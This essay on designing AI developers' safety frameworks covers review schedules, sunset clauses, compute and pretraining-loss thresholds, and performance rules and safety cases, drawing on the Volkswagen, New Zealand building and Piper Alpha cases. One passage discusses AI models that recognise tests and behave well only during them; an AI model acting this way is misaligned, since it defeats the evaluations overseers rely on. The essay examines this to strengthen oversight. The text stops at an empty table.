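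The length of these delays depends heavily on the model's assumptions, so 60 years is not a recommended delay for AI. The damage counts for so much at 3.8% growth because that rate is very close to the discount rate, which growth cannot exceed in the model. The result also reverses if the damage is smaller than the technology's output, and faster growth then favours faster adoption. The more useful finding is that when harm grows with capability and is hard to undo, faster progress does not by itself justify loosening safeguards sooner.

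Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however widely it uses the technology. This is reasonable for some AI risks, since testers can study an unreleased model's ability to write exploits. Other misuses may become visible only after a release, so a company learns little about them by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that trying the technology in a few sectors might be worthwhile in such cases. They also note that faster adoption can be the best choice if regulation or something else prevents misuse.

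In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They also sometimes adopt it in the wrong order, because the uses that are worst for society may harm the firm least, as with a social media company that profits from disinformation. A tax on each sector equal to the harm its firms ignore would correct this, but regulators would need detailed knowledge of every sector. A simpler policy is a regulatory sandbox, in which firms may use the technology freely where the potential damage is low but must wait until a set date to use it elsewhere. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some sandbox always does better than no regulation. A developer could likewise loosen a safeguard first for uses where a mistake would be minor. OpenAI's limits on Astra's most advanced cyber uses worked in a similar way.

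### How long should a commitment stand before review?

Besides deciding whether to wait for a particular test, a company needs a routine for revising its framework's commitments as evidence accumulates, and it has to decide how often to use that routine.

Labour economists have studied the same problem for wage agreements. Renegotiating every week would be expensive for unions and employers, but under a ten-year contract the wage would drift away from what either side would accept. Gray (1978), in *On Indexation and Contract Length*, modelled this trade-off, and Dye (1985), in *Optimal Length of Labor Contracts*, extended the analysis to contracts without a fixed length. Wallace (1987), in *Essays on Labor Contract Duration*, explains that most such models combine a fixed cost for each negotiation with a cost that rises with the length of the contract and with uncertainty.

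A simple version gives a formula for safety commitments. Let C be the cost of a review, including staff time, outside advice and the directors' attention. Let the monthly loss from an outdated commitment start at zero after each review and rise by v every month. If reviews are T months apart, the losses between two of them add up to vT²/2. The average cost per month is therefore

C/T + vT/2.

Reviewing more often raises C/T and lowers vT/2. The total is lowest when C/T² = v/2, which gives

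T = √(2C/v).

With C = 50 and v = 1, the best interval between reviews is ten months. With v = 4, it is five months. Commitments then go out of date four times as fast, but the company should review them only twice as often because each review still costs 50.

A company doesn't need precise estimates to use the formula, because reviewing at twice or half the ideal interval raises the total cost by only 25%. The formula also gives the review cost at which a company's actual interval would be ideal. OpenAI left its framework unrevised for the sixteen months before Astra's test results, an interval that would have been ideal only if a review cost 128 times v. The yearly review that California's SB-53 requires is ideal if a review costs 72 times v.

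If the right commitment drifts unpredictably and the harm is the square of the gap, the losses grow steadily, as the formula assumes. If the drift is predictable, the company can write it into the commitment. Many wage agreements do this with a clause that raises pay along with the cost of living. Rich and Tracy (2000), in *Uncertainty and Labor Contract Durations*, found such a clause in 34% of major American union contracts negotiated between 1970 and 1995. Fewer than 5% had a reopener, which obliges the two sides to renegotiate one specific wage increase partway through the contract. In a minority of these, the reopening was triggered by a set movement in prices instead of a date. A developer could similarly promise to review its cyber threshold whenever a new model beats the last one by a stated margin, without reopening the rest of the framework.

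Rich and Tracy also tested whether uncertainty shortens contracts in practice. Contracts were shorter when output was more uncertain, and also when inflation was more uncertain under two of the three measures used. The results favoured Gray over the plausible opposing argument that workers who fear swings in the economy more than employers do will want longer contracts as insurance, most of all when conditions are unstable.

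The insurance argument should carry more weight for safety frameworks than it did in labour negotiations. A union has to agree to every new contract, so workers can refuse a worse deal. The people a safety commitment protects usually have no say in its reviews, and each review gives the company another chance to weaken it. Suppose each review takes time worth 50 and carries a 1% chance of weakening the commitment in a way that does harm worth 15,000. The expected loss from each review, including the time, is then 200.

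| Cost of each review | v = 1 | v = 4 | v = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 months | 5 months | 2.5 months |
| 200 | 20 months | 10 months | 5 months |

The risk of wrongly loosening a commitment doubles the best interval between reviews, however quickly knowledge changes. A company can avoid much of the conflict between reviewing often and limiting this risk by reviewing commitments for tightening and loosening separately. Reviews that can only tighten commitments don't carry the extra risk, so the company can hold them every few months and consider loosening less often.

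Habit will probably interfere with any such schedule. In Rich and Tracy's data on labor contracts, 93% of those settled on time lasted a whole number of years, give or take a month, because many unions and employers preferred to bargain in the same season. In 35% of all negotiations, they settled late and backdated the terms, which is possible for a wage increase but not for a safeguard.

### How fast are capabilities changing?

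The most widely used measure of how fast AI models are improving comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model is likely to complete half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), time horizons doubled every four months in METR's original chart. At that pace, they would have grown sixteenfold during the sixteen months in which OpenAI did not update its framework.

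The measured pace of progress seems fairly reliable, but a single model's score is much less so. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to nearly five months of progress at the original pace. A company that tied a threshold to a particular time horizon could easily trigger it nearly five months too early or too late.

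It is harder to say what this implies for v. If the harm from an outdated commitment grows with the number of doublings since the last review, v is constant and so is the best interval. If the harm grows with the time horizon itself, v also doubles every four months. An ideal interval of ten months would then shrink to about five after eight months, and to two and a half after sixteen. No board could keep shortening the interval for long, so the company would have to review commitments whenever test results changed, regardless of the date. There is reason to doubt both versions, because equal multiples of the time horizon are not equal increases in ability, let alone in danger. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports that, across 228 tasks and 26 models, going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five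 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Measurement is also falling behind. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and it had not published results for several recent ones. In November it released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in their paper's title that AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure". A company that plans to wait for a conclusive test should therefore ask whether one will exist when it needs the answer.

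AI progress is also uneven across tasks. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, including much of hacking, at which Astra far outdid its predecessor. A single review date for a whole framework makes little sense if the cyber threshold can go out of date from one model to the next while other thresholds barely change. The formula would give each threshold its own review interval.

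### What should happen when the time runs out?

A review date requires a company to reconsider a commitment. A sunset clause makes the commitment expire unless the company renews it. Legislators use sunset clauses to force a new decision, but these clauses also favor opponents of the commitment, who get their way if nobody acts.

Two American laws suggest that an expiry date doesn't guarantee a fresh look at the evidence. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It also limited the 1994 assault weapons ban to ten years, and let it lapse in 2004. The outcome may depend mostly on which side can block a renewal, though two cases can't establish a pattern. American labour agreements avoid this problem because their terms on pay and conditions generally stay in force after expiry until the two sides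 sign a new agreement or reach an impasse.

The test example shows why the default matters. Suppose that after the test the board fails to decide 20% of the time, because it is busy or divided, and otherwise follows the result. If the safeguard stays in place when the board does nothing, the company sometimes misses a safe release, and the value of waiting falls from 7.36 to 5.89. If the safeguard expires instead, an unsafe model sometimes loses its protection. The value is then 5.76 with L = 100, which is almost the same, but −8.64 with L = 1,000.

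Safeguards against severe harm should have review dates but no expiry dates, so that they stay in force if nobody acts. Sunset clauses suit permissions, such as a limited release or the use of an escape clause, because the protection returns when the permission lapses. Review and expiry dates also have to be soon enough to matter. The proposed ban on state AI laws would have expired after ten years. In that time, the length of tasks AI can complete would double about 17 times at METR's original estimate of one doubling every seven months.

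Expiry is the better default for minor commitments (in the example, safeguards with L below 92). These could include reporting formats, internal paperwork and tests that no longer provide much information. Without expiry, they accumulate because nobody finds the time to remove them.

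## How precise should a safety threshold be?

How soon a commitment goes out of date depends partly on its wording. Suppose a developer restricts any model that solves more than 12 of 20 listed hacking tasks. Once every new model solves all 20, the limit no longer separates the dangerous models from the rest. A promise to restrict models that could enable major attacks would still apply, but somebody would have to decide which models it covers. Legal scholars call the limit a rule, because its content is set in advance, and the promise a standard, because its content is worked out when a case arises.

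### When a precise rule repays its cost

Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, analyzed how precise a law should be in terms of cost. They expected precise rules where people behave similarly, and noted that detailed rules become outdated more easily when conditions change. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, set out the trade-off more fully. A rule usually costs more to create, because lawmakers must find out beforehand what it should require. A standard usually costs more to apply, because everyone who wants to comply, and every court that judges them, must interpret it. A rule is therefore worth its higher initial cost when it will apply to many similar cases.

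To write a rule, an AI developer has to design tests, try them on older models and agree on a cut-off. The company recovers this cost each time staff can compare a new model's score with a number instead of asking experts to spend weeks on a judgment. Suppose a rule costs 20 units more to write than a standard and saves 2 units per model, and the company produces six models a year. The rule recovers its extra cost after ten models, or twenty months. If it is out of date in eight months, it covers only four models and saves 8 units, so the standard is cheaper by 12.

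In general, let F be the extra cost of writing the rule, s the saving per model, n the number of models per month and D the number of months before the rule is out of date. The rule is cheaper when

n × D × s > F.

| Models a year | Months before the rule is out of date | Models covered | Total saving | Saving minus cost of writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 8 | −12 |
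| 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 | −12 |
| 12 | 8 | 8 | 16 | −4 |
| 18 | 8 | 12 | 24 | 4 |

Rapid progress doesn't always favour standards over rules. If models appear twice as often and the rule lasts half as long, the rule still covers four models and the result is the same. The comparison depends on how many models the company can judge before the rule goes out of date.

The calculation also assumes that someone will replace the rule on time. *Rules and Reversibility* imagines a highway speed limit of 60 miles an hour when better cars and roads will soon make 80 safe. Legislators might still choose 60 today if they expect to raise it later. But the paper warns that judges who apply a precise rule have little incentive to ask whether it still suits current conditions. Legislators who doubt that anyone will raise the limit therefore have a reason to require "a safe speed" instead.

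### Who interprets the standard?

Unlike a judge who decides whether a driver's speed was safe, a developer that interprets its own standard often has a stake in the answer. A vague word lets the developer choose the answer it prefers. The developer may also be the only party that knows what a safeguard would cost, so it can exaggerate the cost when deciding what is "appropriate".

Suppose self-serving readings of the standard cause an average harm of 4 per model. The rule then saves 6 per model instead of 2, or 24 over four models, which is more than it cost to write even though it lasts only eight months. In this example, the rule is the better choice whenever the harm exceeds 3 per model. But if other people suffer that harm, the company counts only the saving of 2 and still prefers the standard. A company that writes its own framework will therefore tend to make it too vague.

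Precise rules also have a weakness. Kaplow (1997) observes in *General Characteristics of Rules* that people devise schemes to get round simple commands. A developer can avoid a simple rule by changing its product until the rule no longer applies, whereas to avoid a standard it has to argue about what the standard means.

Kaplow's 1992 article separates two features of a law that are easy to confuse: whether lawmakers set its content in advance, and how detailed it is. "No model above this size" and a forty-page test procedure are both rules, but the procedure should misclassify fewer models. When a simple rule fails, the remedy may be a more detailed rule rather than a standard.

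### Counting the operations used in training

The best-known precise rules in AI are based on the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶, and California's SB-53 uses the same number to define a frontier model. Lawmakers chose this measure because a developer can calculate the total before training begins, when there is no model to test. Developers also have little room to interpret the total in their own favor.

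Thresholds set in computing operations become outdated as developers learn to do more with each operation. If better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two. To keep covering models with that ability, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold to a ninth of its current level within two years.

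In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many of them took far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

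backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that these totals include reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not reach them by leaving out the later stage of training. The post calls the news bad for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have exceeded 10²⁶, and that the most dangerous abilities may still need that much. This is a fair qualification, but it makes the threshold depend on where dangerous abilities first appear, which nobody knew when lawmakers chose the number.

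Missing a dangerous model can matter even when the law still covers its developer. SB-53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. If Anthropic's largest models exceed 10²⁶ operations, the company remains a frontier developer, but it might not have to publish that report for a smaller model that is just as dangerous. Counting operations is still an easy way to decide which models somebody must test, but a low count is poor evidence that a model needs no test.

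### Measuring how well a model predicts text

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI suggested that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss "and other measurements", and wait to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower figure is better. A limit based on loss would go out of date less easily than one based on the number of training operations. A better training method can let a model learn as much with fewer operations, but the loss still reflects what it has learned.

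However, the loss does not reflect what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

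Kaplan has two further objections. A developer could easily adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. A limit on the first stage alone would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has its own proposals for slowing down, but the scores support the first objection whatever Anthropic's motives.

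Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that developers could game the measure. A company could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, and that model would be bad at predicting ordinary text. But they think a promise to write "a viable safety case" would be even easier to game, because it names no concrete measure. They conclude that a limit on loss would be good, though less good than other proposals, and could be part of a larger set of limits.

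Kaplan takes roughly the same position, and would track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, as well as the loss. A rule that combines several measures takes more work to write and apply, and its drafters have to decide how the measures fit together. The restriction should apply when any one measure crosses its limit. If all of them had to, a developer could avoid the restriction by keeping just one within its limit.

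### Describing what a model can do

Most developers' frameworks define thresholds by dangerous abilities instead of inputs. These definitions still apply when training methods change. OpenAI's Critical threshold, for example, covers a model that can break into "many" hardened systems, however the company trained it. But someone has to establish that the model can do so. For Astra, this took weeks of testing, and OpenAI still had to decide how many systems count as "many".

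Developers also describe similar dangers in ways that are hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) examines three companies' approaches to cyber thresholds. OpenAI's High level depends on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the result, "additional expected harm at severe scale". The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching DeepMind's. The version of Anthropic's policy before 3.0 described the danger but put off setting a threshold, and version 3.0 dropped the category.

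Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research used to describe a model that had substantially accelerated AI progress, and gave "2x" as an example. Version 3.0 of the framework kept the general description and dropped the example. Under the old wording, it would have been hard to argue that tripling the rate of progress fell short, even though 2x was not a strict limit. DeepMind now has more room to argue about what "substantially" means. Zhu found that 75% of the traced changes in developers' frameworks weakened or removed a commitment, so outsiders have some reason to be suspicious.

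DeepMind could reply that the number implied more precision than anyone could achieve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard such a threshold is to apply. METR had unusually good access to the company, but much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative to avoid helping competitors, so readers cannot repeat METR's assessment.

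A numerical threshold is worth keeping even when measurement is poor, as long as the framework also specifies who makes the estimate and what happens when it is uncertain. Suppose two honest assessors read the same evidence, and one estimates that AI has multiplied the pace of research by 1.5 while the other estimates 2.5. A threshold of 2x would not settle which of them is right, but both would know what they disagree about, and better measurements could resolve it. If the threshold were defined only as a "substantial" increase, they could agree on 2.5 and still disagree about whether the model has crossed it.

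### One threshold for several developers

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) recommends that governments start with high-level principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure, and probably move towards specific rules over time. It gives three reasons: the risks change quickly, many safety practices are still new, and developers are best placed to improve those practices. Specific rules written too early could soon be out of date and encourage companies to follow the wording of the rules rather than their purpose.

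The recommendation to start with principles depends heavily on supervision. Schuett and colleagues want regulators to watch closely how developers apply the principles and to urgently build their own expertise. When a developer interprets its own framework, nobody supervises it in this way. Starting with principles is therefore a better plan for a well-staffed regulator than for a company setting its own commitments. The right time to become more specific can also differ between risks, since researchers already have repeatable tests for some kinds of hacking but much weaker evidence about biological weapons.

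Anterola and colleagues propose making thresholds more specific across the industry by having every developer accept a common minimum threshold and a shared procedure for measuring it. Developers could still set stricter thresholds of their own. The cost calculation gives this idea some support. If three companies each produce six models a year, a shared rule that lasts eight months covers twelve models, while a rule for one company would cover only four. The shared rule saves 24 and costs 20 to write, so it is worthwhile for the three companies together even though it would not be for one alone. However, the companies would have to bargain to agree on it, and if that added more than 4 to the cost, the rule would cost more than it saved.

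For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they would set the threshold by expected harm. For each route an attacker could take, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm each success does. They then subtract the harm that would happen without AI and add up the results for all routes. The total depends on how a company releases the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that the threshold is $1 billion of added harm a year and that a model would add $800 million if anyone could use it through the company's servers. If restricting access cuts the harm to 30% of that, the total is $240 million. If publishing the weights doubles it, the total is $1.6 billion, which is above the threshold.

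The method produces exact figures from inexact inputs. An attack often needs several stages to succeed in turn, so the model multiplies their probabilities. If each of five stages has a 50% chance of success, the attack succeeds 3.1% of the time. At 60% each, it succeeds 7.8% of the time, which makes the estimated harm two and a half times as large. Anterola and colleagues call their inputs illustrative and would replace them with incident records, expert estimates and better tests.

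The answer would be hard to check afterwards, either. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An extra $1 billion would be 0.2% of the central figure, far too little to notice in the totals. It would be a much larger share of the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024, but those reports leave out most of the damage.

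Their results differ by type of danger. They find a common cyber threshold feasible at about OpenAI's High level, but not at Critical, because the other two companies have no equivalent level. For biology, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support any number. For AI research, they propose measuring the usual rate of AI progress and checking whether a model breaks the trend. They think this would cover all three companies' wording. It would also restore some of the precision DeepMind gave up, although METR's experience suggests the measurement would be contentious.

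### Between a rule and a standard

A developer can combine a broad standard with a precise default. For example, its framework could restrict models that "could enable major cyberattacks", and treat any model that solves more than 12 of 20 listed tasks as meeting that description. Staff could apply the default quickly in ordinary cases, but a low score would not exempt a model. They could still restrict one that solves only five tasks but does something alarming that the list left out.

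The EU's AI Act uses its threshold as a rebuttable presumption. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the company can try to show that it exceptionally does not, and the European Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is comparably capable, so a company cannot be sure of avoiding designation by training more efficiently.

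The right to contest a restriction is less useful when the danger is more severe. Suppose a test flags ten models, seven dangerous and three harmless. A strict rule restricts all ten. Under a rebuttable presumption, an outside assessor clears two of the three harmless models, but also wrongly clears each dangerous one 5% of the time, or 0.35 of them on average. The presumption is better only if wrongly clearing a dangerous model is less than 5.7 times as bad as needlessly restricting a harmless one. If it is 100 times as bad, the assessor would have to wrongly clear fewer than one in 350 dangerous models for the presumption to be better. For the most severe dangers, a developer may therefore do better with a strict rule until assessors are far more reliable. The case for a strict rule is stronger if the developer assesses itself.

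The third form puts the standard in the main text and the numbers in a technical annex that is easier to update. In the earlier example, a rule that cost 20 to write and lasted eight months left the company 12 worse off than a standard. If staff can update the numbers for 2, each update gains 6 over the next eight months, and the rule breaks even after two years. If every update had to go through the full board at a cost of 10, the company would lose another 2 each time. In the EU's version of this arrangement, the Commission can amend the 10²⁵ threshold without asking the legislature to pass the whole Act again.

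An annex that is easy to update is also easy to loosen. Staff could keep the threshold meaningful by replacing a test that every model passes with a harder one, but they could also raise the limit from 12 tasks to 16 because the next model solves 15. A company can tell these changes apart by trying any proposed test on its earlier models. If the new test flags every model that the old one flagged, staff could adopt it themselves. If it misses any of them, the change should need the same approval as loosening the main text. The result depends on which earlier models are used, so the annex should list them in advance and include some that came close to the threshold. In biology, where there is no defensible number yet, the annex could specify which studies count as evidence and who reads them.

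## Should a commitment name the safeguard or the result?

A threshold determines when a developer has to act, but the commitment must also specify what the developer has to do. It can name a safeguard, such as a filter that screens every request for help with biological weapons. Or it can name a result, such as keeping the risk of a catastrophe acceptably low, and let the developer choose how to achieve it. Regulators call the first kind of requirement prescriptive and the second performance-based.

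A commitment to a safeguard or to a result can be exact or vague. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) gives the example of plants growing beside a railway line. A regulator could require the railway to stop them from becoming a fire hazard, or to keep them at least three feet from the track. Both rules name a result and let the railway decide how to achieve it, but only the three-foot rule is exact.

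### Why a named result should last longer

Suppose a company promises to use a certain filter, which stops 95% of the 1,000 attempts at misuse it faces each month, so 50 succeed. Attackers then discover a trick that lowers the filter's success rate to 60%, and 400 succeed. The company is still keeping its promise. If it had promised to let no more than 50 attempts succeed a month, it would have to improve the filter or add another safeguard, and nobody would need to amend the commitment.

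Coglianese and colleagues, summarising a workshop of regulators and researchers, describe the same advantage in other industries. Performance rules can accommodate new technology and new hazards, and each firm can look for the cheapest way to comply.

The advantage of naming the result depends on someone being able to measure it. A regulator can measure a factory's emissions by putting a monitor in the chimney. Nobody can measure a nuclear reactor's safety this way, because meltdowns are too rare, so engineers have to predict it with models. A promise about catastrophic AI risk has the same problem. Suppose a developer promises to keep the chance of a catastrophe below one in 1,000 a year. It would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the developer had kept its promise. A developer running ten times the promised risk would still have about a 90% chance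 of going ten years without one.

Prescriptive rules are easier to check, and some firms, especially small ones, prefer to be told what to do. Coglianese and colleagues suggest that these rules might be preferable where the risk is high and existing technology is known to work well. AI meets the first condition more clearly than the second. A prescriptive rule can also hide how little anyone knows, because a company can install the required filter without finding out how much harm it prevents.

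A performance rule can fail even when the result is measurable if it leaves out something that matters. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017) recounts that American regulators once required medicine containers that children could not easily open. Adults struggled with them too, so many left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. An AI developer could similarly meet a limit on dangerous answers by refusing most questions about biology, and researchers might then switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

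The workshop's organisers looked for systematic studies comparing the two kinds of rule and found none. More than a decade later, *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) found that the case for performance rules was still largely theoretical. The best evidence therefore comes from case histories, which show how the rules work but not how often they succeed.

### New Zealand's leaking houses

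New Zealand brought in a performance-based building code on January 1, 1993, to encourage innovation. It let builders use "alternative solutions" if they could show that these met the code's goals. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* explains why many of the new houses rotted. From the mid-1990s, builders put up Mediterranean-style houses with no eaves and a continuous outer skin of plaster or fibre cement. There was often no gap behind the skin for water to drain away, and from 1995 the timber frame was often untreated. Wind drove rain into cracks, the water stayed there, and the frames rotted.

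The accounting firm PwC estimated in 2009 that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes had the problem. Its central estimate was 42,000 homes, with a total repair cost of NZ$11.3 billion.

Builders had made these changes one at a time and for different reasons. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, describe a drift that removed one line of defence after another. Even the people who warned about particular changes did not foresee their combined effect. The same could happen to an AI company that reviews each safeguard separately. Suppose three independent safeguards each stop 90% of attacks, so that one attack in 1,000 gets past all of them. If the company replaces each with a cheaper one that stops 70%, each replacement only triples the number of successful attacks, but all three together raise it to 27 in 1,000.

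Local authorities and private certifiers were supposed to check the result, but *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) reports that they often could not judge the new wall systems and had little guidance from central government. Developers could choose a lenient authority to build under, or a private certifier, and standards fell as a result.

May doubts that the performance-based code was the original cause, because similar walls leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States under more prescriptive codes. But Vancouver banned the construction method until Canada had updated its code. May thinks New Zealand would probably have had leaks under its old rules too, but would have dealt with them before they became a crisis. This judgment is counterfactual, but the comparison with Vancouver supports it.

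The reform's net cost was also lower than the repair bill. Layton's rough calculation puts it at about NZ$1.4 billion in 1991 terms, and Zuccollo and Hensen note that a productivity gain of 1.8% a year would have offset it. Nevertheless, the law lasted little more than a decade, even though its goal of dry houses never went out of date. In 2004 the government replaced it with one that was still performance-based but more prescriptive. Many of the responsible builders had gone out of business, and owners with ruined homes wanted compensation. Zuccollo and Hensen conclude that even a beneficial law cannot last if it has no way to avoid or deal with large losses that fall on a few people.

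### Cars that recognised the test

American limits on nitrogen oxides from cars are performance rules, and the government checked compliance with a laboratory test on rollers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen's engineers found that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the limit and sell well. They wrote software that recognised the test by its published driving pattern and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

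Volkswagen sold about 590,000 cars in the United States with software that reduced emissions during laboratory tests. The government's test did not expose the software. In 2014 West Virginia University published emissions measurements taken on the road, which were much higher than the laboratory results. For more than 18 months afterward, Volkswagen misled regulators about the reason for the difference.

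Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* concludes that a performance rule is only as effective as the test used to check compliance. It describes how makers of truck engines programmed them in the 1990s to pass the official test and then pollute more on the open road. The trucks emitted over a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides.

A prescriptive rule might not have stopped Volkswagen either. Its cars had emission controls, so they could have passed an inspection that checked only for the equipment. Measuring emissions in ordinary use exposed the fraud. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records that the agency announced new screening for software that cheats emissions tests a week after it accused the company. The agency could change the test without changing the pollution limit it enforced. An AI developer could likewise make its promised result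 hard to loosen while letting outside testers vary their methods without warning.

Volkswagen's engineers cheated on purpose, but an AI model can learn to tell a test from real use without its developer intending it. Bengio and colleagues found that this had become more common by 2026. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. The developer will measure a rate of 0.2%. If it has promised to stay below 0.5%, it will report in good faith that it has succeeded, although the true rate is four times the limit. More tests of the same kind would make the developer more confident in the wrong figure.

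Benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) also become outdated, as the quick biology tests and METR's older tasks have. So a promise to stay below a certain score, though it appears to be about results, can become outdated as quickly as a promise to use a certain filter.

### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On July 6, 1988, leaking gas condensate exploded on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and 167 people died. At the time, Britain regulated offshore safety mainly through detailed prescriptive rules. *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, by Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, explains that these rules encouraged companies to concentrate on compliance instead of assessing the risks of each workplace. Inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly, and the government had successfully prosecuted its operator for some of the faults they found. But the public inquiry led by Lord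 Cullen found that the system paid too little attention to how the company managed safety, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1990).

Cullen recommended putting the burden of proof on the operator. Under regulations that Britain adopted in 1992, every installation needs a safety case, a document showing that the operator has adequate systems for managing safety and has reduced the risk from major accidents to the lowest level that is reasonably practicable. From the end of November 1995, it was illegal to operate an installation without a safety case that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had accepted.

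HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) shows that acceptance of a safety case was more than a formality. By March 1995 assessors had raised 13 issues that an operator had to resolve before acceptance and 575 that might prevent acceptance. One company replaced six mooring lines. Another, which had not shown that the risks on its drilling rig were tolerable, withdrew its safety case and stopped offering the rig in Britain.

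HSE also examined 13 installations whose safety cases included enough figures to compare the risks before and after planned improvements. The expected number of deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19, or by about 70%. However, the operators and their contractors made these predictions, and three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. Some of the work would have happened anyway. The industry had spent or committed between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion on the regulations by the end of 1995.

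Later, more direct evidence comes from Acheampong and colleagues, who found that oil and gas leaks declined between 1995 and 2011, after allowing for the age, type and location of installations. Energy Voice reports the average fall as 3.2% a year. But the data begin after the regulations took effect, so they cannot show how much of the decline the safety cases caused. Near the disaster's thirtieth anniversary, SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, reported HSE's warning that operators had still come "perilously close to disaster" in recent years.

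Britain has amended the regulations since 1992 but kept the central duty, perhaps partly because of its wording. The duty is to do what is reasonably practicable, so it tightens without an amendment if a risk that was too expensive to remove in 1992 becomes cheap to remove. HSE can also track leaks, which are common enough to count, instead of waiting for another explosion.

### What would an AI safety case have to prove?

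A safety case for an AI model would be a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a stated use. The developer might argue that the model cannot cause the harm in question. Once the model is too capable for that argument, the developer has to argue that safeguards would prevent the harm, whether the threat comes from a malicious user or the model itself.

Requiring a safety case before release puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under a capability threshold, ambiguous evidence can leave a model unrestricted because nobody has shown that it is dangerous. With a safety case, the same ambiguity counts against release. This difference would matter most in biology, where the evidence has been least clear.

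The burden means little if the developer also judges its own argument. Coglianese and colleagues report one participant's worry about "legitimate self-delusion", in which a company interprets its own models and data too favourably without meaning to deceive anyone. HSE could refuse an operator's case, whereas OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards itself.

When a developer's safety case may be wrong, checking it can reduce risk more than adding safeguards. Suppose the safety case puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in 10,000 but has a 5% chance of containing a serious mistake, in which case the true figure is one in 100. The overall chance is then about six in 10,000, and most of it comes from the possible mistake. Safeguards that cut the developer's estimate to one in 100,000 would lower the overall chance only to about five in 10,000. An outside review that halved the chance of a mistake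 would lower it to about 3.5 in 10,000.

Developers could make their promises easier to check by choosing results closer to what testers can observe.

| What the developer promises | What an outsider could check | How the promise could fail |
|---|---|---|
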